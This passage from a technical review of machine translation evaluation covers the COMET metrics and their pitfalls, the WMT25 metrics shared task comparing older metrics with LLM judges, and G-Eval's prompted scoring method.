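$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

### The ranking version

Some human labels show only which of two translations is better. For these, Rei and colleagues built a second version with no regressor. It trains the encoder to place the better translation, $\mathbf{h}^+$, closer than the worse one, $\mathbf{h}^-$, to both the source and the reference. With d for the distance between two vectors and ε for a chosen margin, the *triplet loss* for the reference is

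$$L = \max\{0,\ d(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{h}^+) - d(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{h}^-) + \varepsilon\}$$

The loss also includes the same expression with **s** in place of **r**. If the margin is 1 and the better and worse translations lie at distances of 2.0 and 2.4 from the reference, the **r** term is 0.6. It reaches zero once the worse translation is at least 1 farther from the reference than the better one.

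After training, the model can score a single translation. It takes the harmonic mean f of the translation's distances to the source and the reference, and returns 1/(1 + f). Distances of 3 and 2 give f = 2.4 and a score of 0.29.

### Three training sets

The three original models learned from different labels, so a high score has a different meaning in each.

| Model | Training data | What it predicts |
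|---|---|---|
| COMET-HTER | 173,000 translations from information technology and the life sciences, each with a version corrected by a person | how much editing the translation needs |
| COMET-RANK | pairs of translations from WMT 2017 and 2018 | which translation people would rate higher |
| COMET-MQM | 12,000 customer-support chat translations from English, with marked errors | the severity-weighted errors relative to sentence length |

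Human-mediated translation edit rate (HTER) compares a machine translation with its corrected version. COMET-HTER estimates this rate without access to the corrected version. The pairs for COMET-RANK come from Direct Assessment scores, and WMT kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 25 points on a 100-point scale. COMET-MQM's labels use the minor and major error weights from Freitag and colleagues' version of MQM, and a weight of 10 for critical errors.

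### Results on WMT19

Rei and colleagues tested the models on translations from WMT's 2019 contest. They used a form of Kendall's tau that counts a tie in the metric's scores as a mistake. These are some of the results for translations from English:

| Metric | German | Russian | Kazakh | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.248 | 0.469 | 0.363 | 0.463 |
| BERTScore | 0.363 | 0.585 | 0.540 | 0.568 |
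| COMET-HTER | 0.383 | 0.539 | 0.508 | 0.552 |
| COMET-MQM | 0.398 | 0.615 | 0.534 | 0.564 |
| COMET-RANK | 0.427 | 0.580 | 0.693 | 0.611 |

For German, COMET-RANK ordered about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 68% for BERTScore and 62% for BLEU. The pairs were relatively easy because WMT had again removed those with similar human scores.

On translations from English, the best metric in each of the eight directions was one of the three COMET models. All three beat every other metric in only five directions, although the paper says they do so "across the board". BERTScore beat COMET-HTER and COMET-RANK on Russian, and COMET-HTER and COMET-MQM on Kazakh and Gujarati.

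COMET did less well on translations into English. BERTScore beat COMET-HTER in all seven directions and COMET-MQM in six. COMET-RANK beat BERTScore in six, but it was trained on the same kind of label that the test used, from the previous two years of the same contest. The other two models were trained to predict editing effort or error counts on different kinds of text, so COMET-RANK's closer match to the test probably explains some of its lead over them.

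Rei and colleagues also trained COMET-RANK with and without the source text, using only translations from English. Adding the source raised tau by 0.024 to 0.051 on new translations from English, and by 0.107 to 0.155 on translations into English. The smaller gains are better evidence that the source itself helps, since the larger ones are hard to interpret when the model without sources was trained without any English text.

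A follow-up paper by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, came closer to the original claim. The researchers trained a larger model, COMET-DA, directly on Direct Assessment scores. On the 2019 data, it beat BERTScore in all fifteen directions into and out of English, but they had also used those data for validation.

COMET-RANK did well on single texts but was worse than the regression models at scoring whole systems. The researchers suspect the cause is the 25-point gap between the translations in its training pairs. A model trained only on clear differences may do badly on small ones, and good systems usually differ by small amounts.

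### Later models

Later COMET models learn from MQM as well as Direct Assessment, and some need no reference. *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) combined a model trained on Direct Assessment with a second model trained on MQM to predict both a sentence score and an "OK" or "bad" label for each word. On news translations from 2021, the combination ranked 74% of system pairs in the same order as MQM, compared with 64% for the 2020 model and 53% for BLEU. The comparison may slightly favour the combination, because the researchers tuned the Direct Assessment model's settings on the same 2021 ratings.

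The name COMET-22 can also refer to a single public model, wmt22-comet-da, trained only on Direct Assessment ratings. Most of the experiments described below on COMET's pitfalls use this model.

*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) introduced a reference-free version that encodes the source and the translation as one sequence, so it can relate individual words in one to words in the other. An ensemble of such models won the main part of WMT's 2022 contest for reference-free evaluators, with a Spearman correlation of 0.572 against Direct Assessment. Five hundred rated examples were enough to improve scoring on a new language pair. For one version, the correlation on Pashto–English rose from 0.623 to 0.650.

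A metric can even work better without a reference. In one test, researchers introduced an error into a reference, such as a changed number, and scored the result against the original reference. A metric passed if it gave a higher score to a second correct translation with different wording. BERTScore had failed on a similar test by Hanna and Bojar. Rei and colleagues found that CometKiwi, which uses no reference, was more robust than COMET-22, which uses one. They suggest that words shared with the reference can distort a metric's scores. Both metrics passed every time the error reversed the meaning, but their accuracy on changed numbers was only somewhere above 65%.

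xCOMET also shows where the errors are. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, trained two much larger models, with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters, that mark faulty stretches of text as minor, major or critical. Each works with a source, a reference or both. From the marked errors, xCOMET calculates an MQM-style score:

$$\hat y_{\text{MQM}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{25-(\text{minor}+5\times\text{major}+10\times\text{critical})}{25}\right)$$

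One major and one minor error give 19/25, or 0.76. When a reference is available, this error-based score accounts for two ninths of the final score, and direct predictions from the three combinations of input make up the rest. The training data also included artificial bad translations, such as unrelated sentences and phrases repeated up to ten times. It contained *DEMETR*, Karpinska and colleagues' collection of damaged translations, as well, so *DEMETR* can't serve as an independent test of xCOMET.

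### Empty and wrong-language output

COMET can give surprisingly high scores to output that is obviously useless. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, took one system's translations from English into Russian and replaced them with other text. The average COMET-22 scores were:

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| The system's Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Its Ukrainian translation of the same source | 0.797 |
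| Its Chinese translation of the same source | 0.536 |
| Unrelated Russian sentences | 0.463 |
| Nothing | 0.316 |

A translation into the wrong language can lose very few points if that language is similar to the right one. CometKiwi doesn't use a reference, and nothing else in its input specifies which language the user wanted. Empty output should score zero because it preserves no meaning, but the training data probably contained no empty translations. COMET-22 scored a real translation below empty output in 6 of 2,075 English-to-Chinese cases.

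Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identifier first and setting the score to zero for any output that is empty or in the wrong language. They also suggest checking the results against BLEU or chrF, which score such output almost zero. Developers can instead address part of the problem in training. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google metric whose input includes the names of the source and target languages and whose training data includes artificial examples of bad translations.

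### Software, precision and reporting

The same COMET model can give different scores on different computers because the installed software version may differ. Under Python 3.7, the standard installation command installs an old version. With that version, Zouhar and colleagues got 0.911 for one system's English–Chinese translations, compared with 0.862 with the current version. For English–German, the old version gave a lower score, 0.796 compared with 0.837, so the same correction would not work for both language pairs.

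Lower numerical precision can also make COMET less reliable. Storing the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 made no meaningful difference and halved the running time for English–German on a graphics card. But using 8-bit integers on an ordinary processor cut the share of system pairs in the right order from 88.5% to 38.5%. It also raised the average score from 0.822 to 0.852, which a user could mistake for an improvement.

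Papers often omit the details a reader needs to spot such problems. Of 417 papers that cited COMET, at least 50 reported scores without naming the model. Zouhar and colleagues released sacreCOMET, a tool that generates a short signature listing the model, software version and precision, and finds the right paper to cite.

COMET accepts only one reference at a time, though some users have more. Zouhar and colleagues tried averaging the scores from two references, taking the higher score, and a more elaborate combination of six passes. None was consistently better than using a single reference.

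### Scores from different languages

COMET scores for different language pairs are not on a common scale, partly because of the training data. In WMT's Direct Assessment ratings, the average was 0.51 for German–Czech and 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali. A model trained on these ratings can learn the usual score for each language pair as well as what makes a translation good.

Zouhar and colleagues confirmed this by retraining COMET on altered data. When they removed the lowest quarter of the English–Chinese ratings, the average score for the same test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789. When they removed the highest quarter, it fell to 0.751. In another experiment, they began every training translation with the year of its WMT contest. Labelling the whole test set "2021" then gave an average of 0.749, compared with 0.737 for "2019", a year with lower human ratings. Nobody tags translations like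 this in practice, but a metric could learn to link style or subject matter with higher or lower ratings in the same way.

The writing system may also affect COMET's scores. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (Salvin and Hingmire, 2026) examined COMET-22's scores for translations from English into five Indian languages. Annotators found no errors in the Malayalam or Hindi translation of one sentence, but COMET-22 gave the Malayalam 95.6 out of 100 and the Hindi 33.0. Grouping the languages by script accounted for 22.9% of the variance in scores, but scripts and languages largely coincide, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of script from that of language.

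To separate the two, Salvin and Hingmire rewrote the translations in Latin letters with an automatic transliterator. The score for one error-free Malayalam translation fell from 94.4 to 56.2. COMET-22's correlation with human ratings dropped by 0.19 to 0.39, depending on the language, while BERTScore's dropped by at most 0.06. The encoder splits romanised Indian text into many short pieces that each carry little information, which could explain the drop. The experiment shows that COMET-22 is sensitive to script, but not how much script contributes to the gap between Hindi and Malayalam in their usual scripts, because romanised text is itself unfamiliar to the model.

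Their remedy, COMET-QN, converts the scores for each language to a shared distribution, so that a translation's new score depends on its rank within its own language. When they pooled all five languages, agreement with annotators rose from 0.300 to 0.399. The method keeps the order of translations within each language, so it can't correct mistakes in that order. It also gives every language the same overall distribution, which hides any real difference in average quality between languages.

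Other metrics also have this problem. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that they score equally good translations differently across languages, and that averages over languages disagree with human judgment. It proposes putting the scores on a common scale. Zouhar and colleagues suggest the simpler option of reporting, alongside the average, how many language pairs each system wins.

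### New domains, years and systems

Zhang and colleagues worried that trained metrics may generalise badly to new domains. WMT's contests are a poor test of this because they often reuse the same domains, such as news, from year to year, so success in them is weak evidence of how well a metric would judge medical or legal translations. The organisers of WMT22 nevertheless called trained metrics robust to different domains.

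Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested COMET and other metrics on biomedical texts in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, using about 25,000 MQM ratings in 11 language pairs. Raw correlations from different test sets are hard to compare, so they measured how far each metric's correlation with human ratings exceeded the average for BLEU, chrF and a third overlap metric. For COMET and other trained metrics, this lead was much smaller on biomedical texts than on WMT's usual texts, and sometimes negative. BERTScore's lead did not shrink this way. COMET still had the highest correlation of any metric on the biomedical texts, so the result is a reason to test COMET on such texts rather than replace it with BERTScore.

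The researchers traced the weakness to COMET's training on ratings. Training the encoder on more biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training raised its tau from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. This suggests that a user with a specialised domain could gain a lot from a modest number of ratings. But the study covers only one new domain and assumes that overlap metrics work equally well in that domain and the original one.

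Test results also depend on which qualities vary most among the translations. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) finds that WMT's standard meta-evaluation favours metrics that focus on adequacy (whether a translation preserves the source's meaning) over those that focus on fluency. A large version of CometKiwi also leans towards adequacy. When the researchers added artificial systems to balance the two qualities, COMET-22's accuracy on pairs of systems fell from 0.850 to 0.800, though it stayed in eighth place. Developers who choose models by their WMT results may therefore build the same bias into their metrics.

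Some new translation systems use COMET-like metrics to choose among candidate translations, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour these systems. Competing evaluators are also improving. According to Lavie and colleagues, reference-based baseline metrics still beat LLM judges on single texts in 2025, but *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that every evaluator based on a large language model clearly outperformed both COMET-22 and xCOMET on WMT's 2026 data.

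## The WMT25 shared task: older metrics and LLM judges on harder translations

COMET's developers tested it mostly on texts like those it was trained on. In 2025, the WMT organisers made their test of evaluators harder in several ways, and the usual ranking of evaluators changed. Language models given plain prompts were among the best at ranking whole translation systems. Older metrics that compare the output with a reference, including chrF (2015), scored best on single translations.

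### The 2025 test

The translations came from WMT's contest for translation systems, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The organisers called for an end to easy test sets. Lavie and colleagues used 16 language pairs: English into 13 languages, Czech into German and Ukrainian, and Japanese into Chinese. Several target languages, such as Bhojpuri and Maasai, have little training text. The sources were news, short stories, social media posts and transcripts of speech. A program picked the hard ones by estimating difficulty from the source alone, and a typical segment was a paragraph rather than a sentence. About 20 systems translated each set.

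Annotators rated 14 of the language pairs with ESA and the other two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, with MQM. Each ESA translation received two independent ratings, but the second set arrived late, so the main results use the first. To save effort, annotators rated only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most. The organisers measured those differences with chrF. This may have helped chrF a little in the evaluation, because it removed the texts where the differences it measured were smallest.

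The 48 evaluators were nine baselines, 27 entries from research teams and 12 general-purpose language models. The organisers gave each language model the source and the translation, without a reference or examples, and asked for a whole-number score from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect).

### Two measures of agreement

For whole systems, WMT uses *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA), which compares how sure people and the evaluator are that one system is better than another. For each pair of systems, a statistical test randomly swaps their scores on individual texts, 1,000 times over. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which system A's average lead is at least as large as its real lead. A value near 0 means A is clearly better, a value near 1 means B is, and 0.5 means there is no evidence either way. With N pairs of systems, $p^H$ for the p-value from human scores and $p^m$ for the one from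 the evaluator's scores, *Mind Which Bird You Favour* writes the measure as

$$\mathrm{SPA} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left|p^{H} - p^{m}\right|$$

If the p-value is 0.02 from the human scores and 0.30 from the evaluator's, both sets of scores favour A. Ordinary pairwise accuracy therefore gives full credit, but SPA gives 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 because the evaluator's scores are much weaker evidence for A. If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, the evaluator reverses the order, so ordinary accuracy gives no credit. SPA still gives 0.90 because neither set of scores shows a clear difference.

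To judge evaluators on single texts, WMT uses accuracy with *tie calibration*, which Daniel Deutsch, George Foster and Markus Freitag introduced in 2023. It compares only translations of the same source. The evaluator gets a pair right if it agrees with people on which translation is better, or that the two are tied. People often give two translations the same score, but metrics that return many decimals almost never do. Under tie calibration, any gap between a metric's scores below some threshold therefore counts as a tie, and the threshold is set to give the highest accuracy.

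If people score three translations 80, 80 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.82, 0.81 and 0.70, the metric orders two pairs correctly but misses the tie. Calibration with a threshold of 0.02 treats the first two scores as tied, so the metric gets all three pairs right. Calibration can't separate equal scores, so if a judge gives two translations 85 and people prefer one, the judge still gets that pair wrong.

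### A split result

These are some of the averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

| Evaluator | How it works | Systems (SPA) | Single texts (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | plain prompt, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | reasoning model (OpenAI's o3) with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | plain prompt, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | prompted GPT-4.1 mini, no reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
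| YiSi-1 | word vectors, with idf weights | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | shared runs of characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | word vectors | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | trained on human ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |

GPT-4.1 did best at comparing whole systems but came well behind BERTScore and COMET-22 on single texts. Claude 4 dropped even further, to 0.352 on single texts. Guessing without ties would get about half of the untied pairs right, so poor judgment alone can't easily explain that score. Claude 4 probably gave many translations of the same text identical scores. GEMBA-v2's result supports this explanation, because it combines ten judgments, which should produce finer scores, and it beat GPT-4.1 on single texts despite using a smaller model.

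The missing reference also put the LLM judges at a disadvantage. TASER's accuracy on single texts was 0.549 with a reference and 0.499 without one. The accuracy of Google's MetricX-25, a trained metric, was 0.539 with a reference and 0.524 without one. The difference between GPT-4.1 and YiSi-1 therefore partly reflects the fact that only YiSi-1 had a reference.

The split holds whichever annotator's ratings serve as the gold labels. The second set of ratings is available with references for 12 language pairs. Against those ratings, YiSi-1 averages 0.570 on single texts, chrF 0.568, BERTScore 0.565, COMET-22 0.552 and GPT-4.1 0.496. GPT-4.1 still leads on systems, with 0.841.

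### How much Arabic contributed

Much of the older metrics' lead on single texts comes from one language pair, English to Egyptian Arabic. Many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead, and annotators gave much of the output scores near zero. On this pair, BERTScore's accuracy was 0.672, compared with 0.472 for COMET-22. A metric that matches words against a reference in the right dialect can detect this mistake.

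Another 32 of the 45 evaluators that covered the language pair, including MetricX-25 and CometKiwi, scored either 0.369 or 0.370. This is almost certainly the share of translation pairs that people had tied, which an evaluator can match by calling every pair a tie. No calibration setting gave these evaluators a better result than that.

Leaving English–Arabic out of the averages changes the order. TASER-Ref comes first with 0.558, followed by YiSi-1 (0.555), MetricX-25 with references (0.552) and chrF (0.549). BERTScore and COMET-22 both score 0.544. GPT-4.1 still scores only 0.486, so Arabic does not explain why the plainly prompted judges score low. The high scores of YiSi-1 and chrF still need an explanation, but without Arabic there is no clear gap between older metrics and the best newer ones.

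The same limitation of the accuracy measure is extreme for English–Maasai. Every evaluator scored exactly 0.673 on single texts when compared with the second annotator, so accuracy can't be used there to tell which evaluator is better.

### The organisers' explanations

Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the unusual results: harder source texts, longer and therefore fewer segments, and a wider range of languages and translation quality. All of these changed in the same year, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

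The organisers also checked whether SPA had favoured the overlap metrics. Its statistical test averages the scores of single texts, whereas BLEU and chrF normally pool their counts over the whole test set before calculating a score. With ordinary pairwise accuracy, which avoids the averaging, chrF moved only from 0.789 to 0.783 and GPT-4.1 stayed at 0.849, so the choice of measure did not explain the result. SPA did separate the evaluators more finely, into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10.

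The human references varied in quality. Annotators rated the reference above every system in five language pairs, including English–Arabic, but it ranked around the middle in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. In those three pairs, the average SPA of YiSi-1, BERTScore and the three overlap metrics was 0.14 to 0.16 lower than in the five. COMET-22's was only 0.04 lower, and several LLM judges did better in the three pairs than in the five.

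However, the two groups differ in more than their references. On Czech–German, YiSi-1 scored 0.899, among the highest of any evaluator, even though at least eight systems outranked the reference. YiSi-1's low average comes from its scores on Russian and Chinese.

### Systems tuned to metrics

COMET's poor result on whole systems has a clearer cause. Some developers use automatic metrics to build their translation systems, for example as part of the reward in training. Others use them to choose among several translations that the system generates. *Quality estimation re-ranking* keeps the translation that a reference-free metric scores highest, while *minimum Bayes risk decoding* keeps the one that a metric scores as most similar, on average, to the others. A system that uses a metric in any of these ways may produce text that the metric overrates. Because of this risk, *Preliminary Ranking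 of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* left the official ranking to human evaluation.

To estimate the effect, Lavie and colleagues recalculated SPA on systems unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services:

| Evaluator | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
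| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |

COMET-22's gap behind chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, while results for the metrics that developers rarely optimise hardly changed. A developer who has used a metric to build a system therefore needs a different one to evaluate it. The organisers had also used automatic metrics to help choose which systems' outputs to include. This may have let in more tuned systems than a random selection would have.

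Removing systems also changes how similar the remaining ones are, which confounds the comparison. Command R7B's score fell from 0.568 to 0.478, even though developers are unlikely to have used this small language model as a target. The comparison also covers only whole systems, so it can't explain the results on single texts.

*Mind Which Bird You Favour* offers a more general way to control the effect of which systems take part, which can tilt the results towards metrics that focus on adequacy. It gives the systems unequal weights. With $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ for the weighted variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores, the user chooses a value for

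$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

and an algorithm finds the weights closest to equal that produce it. This keeps real systems in the comparison, but it requires errors sorted into categories, so it would not work on the ESA ratings that make up most of the 2025 data.

### Comparison with a second annotator

The second annotator's ratings gave the organisers a human standard for one practical task, spotting translations bad enough to reject. They called a translation catastrophic if its first ESA score was below 10. For each evaluator, they then found the score threshold that best picked out these translations, as measured by F1. Here F1 combines the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that get flagged. The results, in per cent, include these:

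| Target language | Second annotator | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | BERTScore | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 98 | 77 | 84 | 84 | 79 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 61 | 39 | 51 | 30 |
| Serbian | 86 | 73 | 74 | 50 | 42 |
| Estonian | 24 | 19 | 23 | 16 | 18 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 49 | 54 | 36 | 44 |
| Russian | 13 | 16 | 15 | 10 | 12 |

The second annotator did much better than the programs on the first three languages, where translation systems often used the wrong dialect, language or script. For instance, some wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, and some Bhojpuri output mixed languages. On the other three languages, the best programs matched or beat the second annotator, but the annotators often disagreed about which translations were catastrophic.

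The Arabic scores are less impressive than they look. Many evaluators tied at 76%, the lowest score for that language. An evaluator that flagged every translation as catastrophic would get the same score if about 61% of them were, and a share that high would also be consistent with the ties.

The gap between people and programs was wider when the task was to mark the exact location of errors. The second annotator's F1, measured by the overlap of marked characters, averaged 47%, while the larger xCOMET and Google's GemSpanEval reached about 13%. But agreement between people varied widely by language. It was 93% for Maasai, where annotators often marked the entire text as wrong, and 12% for Japanese.

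### Sentinel metrics

A *sentinel metric* is an evaluator designed to work without information it should need. If its scores still agree well with human judgments, the test may be too easy or may reward a misleading shortcut. The 2025 task included two sentinel metrics. Sentinel-src uses only the source text, so it can estimate how hard the text is to translate but has no information about the translation. Sentinel-cand uses only the translation, so it can assess fluency but can't check the meaning against the source.

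Sentinel-src scored 0.509 on systems and 0.193 on single texts, and sentinel-cand scored 0.572 and 0.494. Lavie and colleagues note that both ranked low, as they should. Even so, sentinel-cand beat all 12 plainly prompted language models on single texts, including GPT-4.1. Tied scores probably explain much of this, since GPT-4.1 ranked systems far better than sentinel-cand did. Sentinel-cand also beat CometKiwi at both levels, and its lead grew on systems unlikely to be tuned to metrics, where it scored 0.684 against 0.551. CometKiwi, unlike sentinel-cand, uses the source, but this evidently helped it little on these texts.

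### Challenge sets

An average can hide rare or systematic failures, so WMT also invites researchers to build *challenge sets*, collections of examples designed to expose a particular weakness. The 2025 task included four.

CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. The drift varies in length and in how closely it stays on topic. Reference-free metrics such as CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores.

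GAMBIT+ tests for gender bias with source texts that mention an occupation without specifying the person's gender. Each text has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise identical and should receive almost the same score. Every evaluator in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference between the two scores. The average gap was below 4% for some metrics but above 70% for rankedCOMET, which converts COMET-22's scores to ranks within each language pair. Ranking can turn a small difference in score into a large one, so rankedCOMET's gap may exaggerate the bias of the underlying model. Most evaluators scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

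MSLC25 covers poor translations, empty text and output in mixed or wrong languages. Some evaluators gave unexpected scores to empty text, a problem that Zouhar and colleagues had already found in COMET.

SSA-MTE has about 12,800 human ratings of translations for 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most evaluators' Spearman correlation with the ratings was below 0.4, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa it fell to about 0.1. chrF performed about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric submitted. This independently supports chrF on languages with little training data, because the results do not depend on the Arabic translations or on WMT's selection of texts.

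### How large a difference matters

Lavie and colleagues also estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for an 80% chance that human ratings would show a significant difference. The minimum gap was 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF, 0.017 for COMET-22 and 6.1 for GPT-4.1.

Much smaller gaps made the evaluators' own scores differ significantly: 0.87 points for BLEU, 0.0041 for COMET-22 and 1.5 for GPT-4.1. A developer can therefore find a statistically significant improvement of one BLEU point that human raters would probably not confirm. These thresholds combine data from 14 language pairs, so they are rough guides, and the organisers warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

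### The 2026 contest

For 2026, the organisers changed the test again, announcing 21 language pairs and a new task of identifying translations with no errors (WMT, 2026). The references would be corrected machine translations or synthetic texts instead of independent human translations. This could especially affect metrics such as chrF and BERTScore, because a corrected machine translation shares much of its wording with the original system's output.

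For evaluators that mark errors, WMT (2026) specified a score that starts at 100 and drops by 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of zero. One major and two minor errors give a score of 85. The planned baselines included xCOMET and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The findings paper is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the website Machine Translate's listing of the programme for the October 2026 conference in Budapest. The subtitle fits the strong results for language models in *Hy-MT3*, but neither source shows whether YiSi-1 and chrF again did best on single texts.

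## G-Eval: scoring text by prompting a language model

The plainly prompted judges in WMT's 2025 test probably did badly on single translations because they gave many of them the same whole-number score. G-Eval, an earlier way of prompting a judge, includes a method for breaking such ties. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) of Microsoft introduced G-Eval to score texts without a reference or any training on human ratings. They tested it with two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (G-Eval-4) and GPT-3.5 (G-Eval-3.5).

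### The prompt and the score

A G-Eval prompt begins with a description of the task and a definition of one quality. The prompt for rating the coherence of news summaries, for example, sets a scale from 1 to 5 and defines a coherent summary as one that builds into an organised body of information rather than a heap of related facts. Each quality has its own prompt, so rating four qualities takes four runs.

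The second part is a list of evaluation steps, which the model writes itself. The developer adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" to the description and lets the model continue. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main topic and key points, check that the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and choose a score. Liu and colleagues call this "auto chain-of-thought". Chain of thought usually means reasoning about a particular case before answering, but these steps are general instructions, the same for every summary. The prompt then gives the article and the summary, and ends with a form where the model enters only a score.

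The third part turns the model's answer into a finer score. Language models usually give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and one number, such as 3, often dominates. G-Eval therefore uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score. If the scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the model gives them probabilities $p(s_1), \dots, p(s_n)$, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

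Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the scores of two summaries:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.15 |
| Summary B | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 3 | 2.85 |

The most likely score is 3 for both texts, so a judge that uses only that score would rate them equal. The weighted score puts A ahead because the model gives 4 a higher probability than 2 for A, and the reverse for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a pair like this to prove that the weighted average can keep information that the most likely score loses. The average also loses some information, because a text that the model is certain deserves a 3 gets the same score as one for which it is split evenly between 2 and 4.

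GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking for each score 20 times. If the 20 answers for summary A were two 2s, thirteen 3s and five 4s, the average would again be 3.15. But the estimate is noisy. With the probabilities in the table, 20 answers for each summary would fail to put A ahead of B about 6% of the time.

### Tests on summaries and dialogue

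The main test used SummEval, in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Its consistency ratings measure factual consistency with the article. Liu and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation separately for the 16 summaries of each article and then averaged the results. Detecting that some articles are easier to summarise than others therefore doesn't raise an evaluator's correlation.

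| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.165 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 |
| G-Eval-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

UniEval is a much smaller model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality. G-Eval-4 barely beat it on coherence but had a clear lead on relevance. The published average for G-Eval-4 is 0.514, but its four correlations average 0.536. The published figure may be left over from an earlier draft, and G-Eval-4 ranks first with either average.

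Topical-Chat, which tests how well evaluators rate conversation, has 60 conversations, each with an interesting fact and six possible replies, two of them written by people. Human raters scored the replies for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether a reply uses the fact). The average Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.588 for G-Eval-4, 0.585 for G-Eval-3.5 and 0.417 for UniEval. G-Eval-4's stronger backend made almost no difference to the average, and G-Eval-3.5 did better on engagingness.

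QAGS tests only factual consistency, using summaries from two news datasets. The underlying model mattered much more on this test. G-Eval-4 had an average correlation of 0.611 and G-Eval-3.5 had 0.461, which was below UniEval's 0.575. On the CNN/DailyMail half, where summaries reuse much of the article's wording, G-Eval-4 (0.685) did about as well as BARTScore (0.680), a metric based on how probable a smaller model finds the text. On the XSum half, where summaries are more heavily reworded, BARTScore fell to 0.159 and BERTScore to 0.008, while G-Eval-4 reached 0.537.

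### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues also tested G-Eval-4 on SummEval with parts of the method removed. Some of their published averages do not match the figures for the four qualities, so the table also gives averages recalculated from those figures.

| Version | Spearman, published | Spearman, recalculated | Kendall's tau, published | Kendall's tau, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
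| Full G-Eval-4 | 0.514 | 0.536 | 0.418 | 0.443 |
| No probability weighting | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.462 |
| No evaluation steps | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.407 | 0.431 |
| Only a request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.465 | 0.377 | 0.380 |

Most of G-Eval's performance comes from GPT-4 itself. Without definitions or steps, GPT-4 did about as well as UniEval. Weighting helped the weaker backend more, raising G-Eval-3.5's average Spearman correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

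Removing the weighting from G-Eval-4 lowered Spearman's correlation but raised Kendall's tau. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to ties. Common statistical software calculates tau-b, which leaves tied pairs out of part of the denominator. With C concordant and D discordant pairs out of N, and with $T_h$ pairs tied in the human ratings and $T_e$ in the evaluator's,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_h)(N-T_e)}}$$

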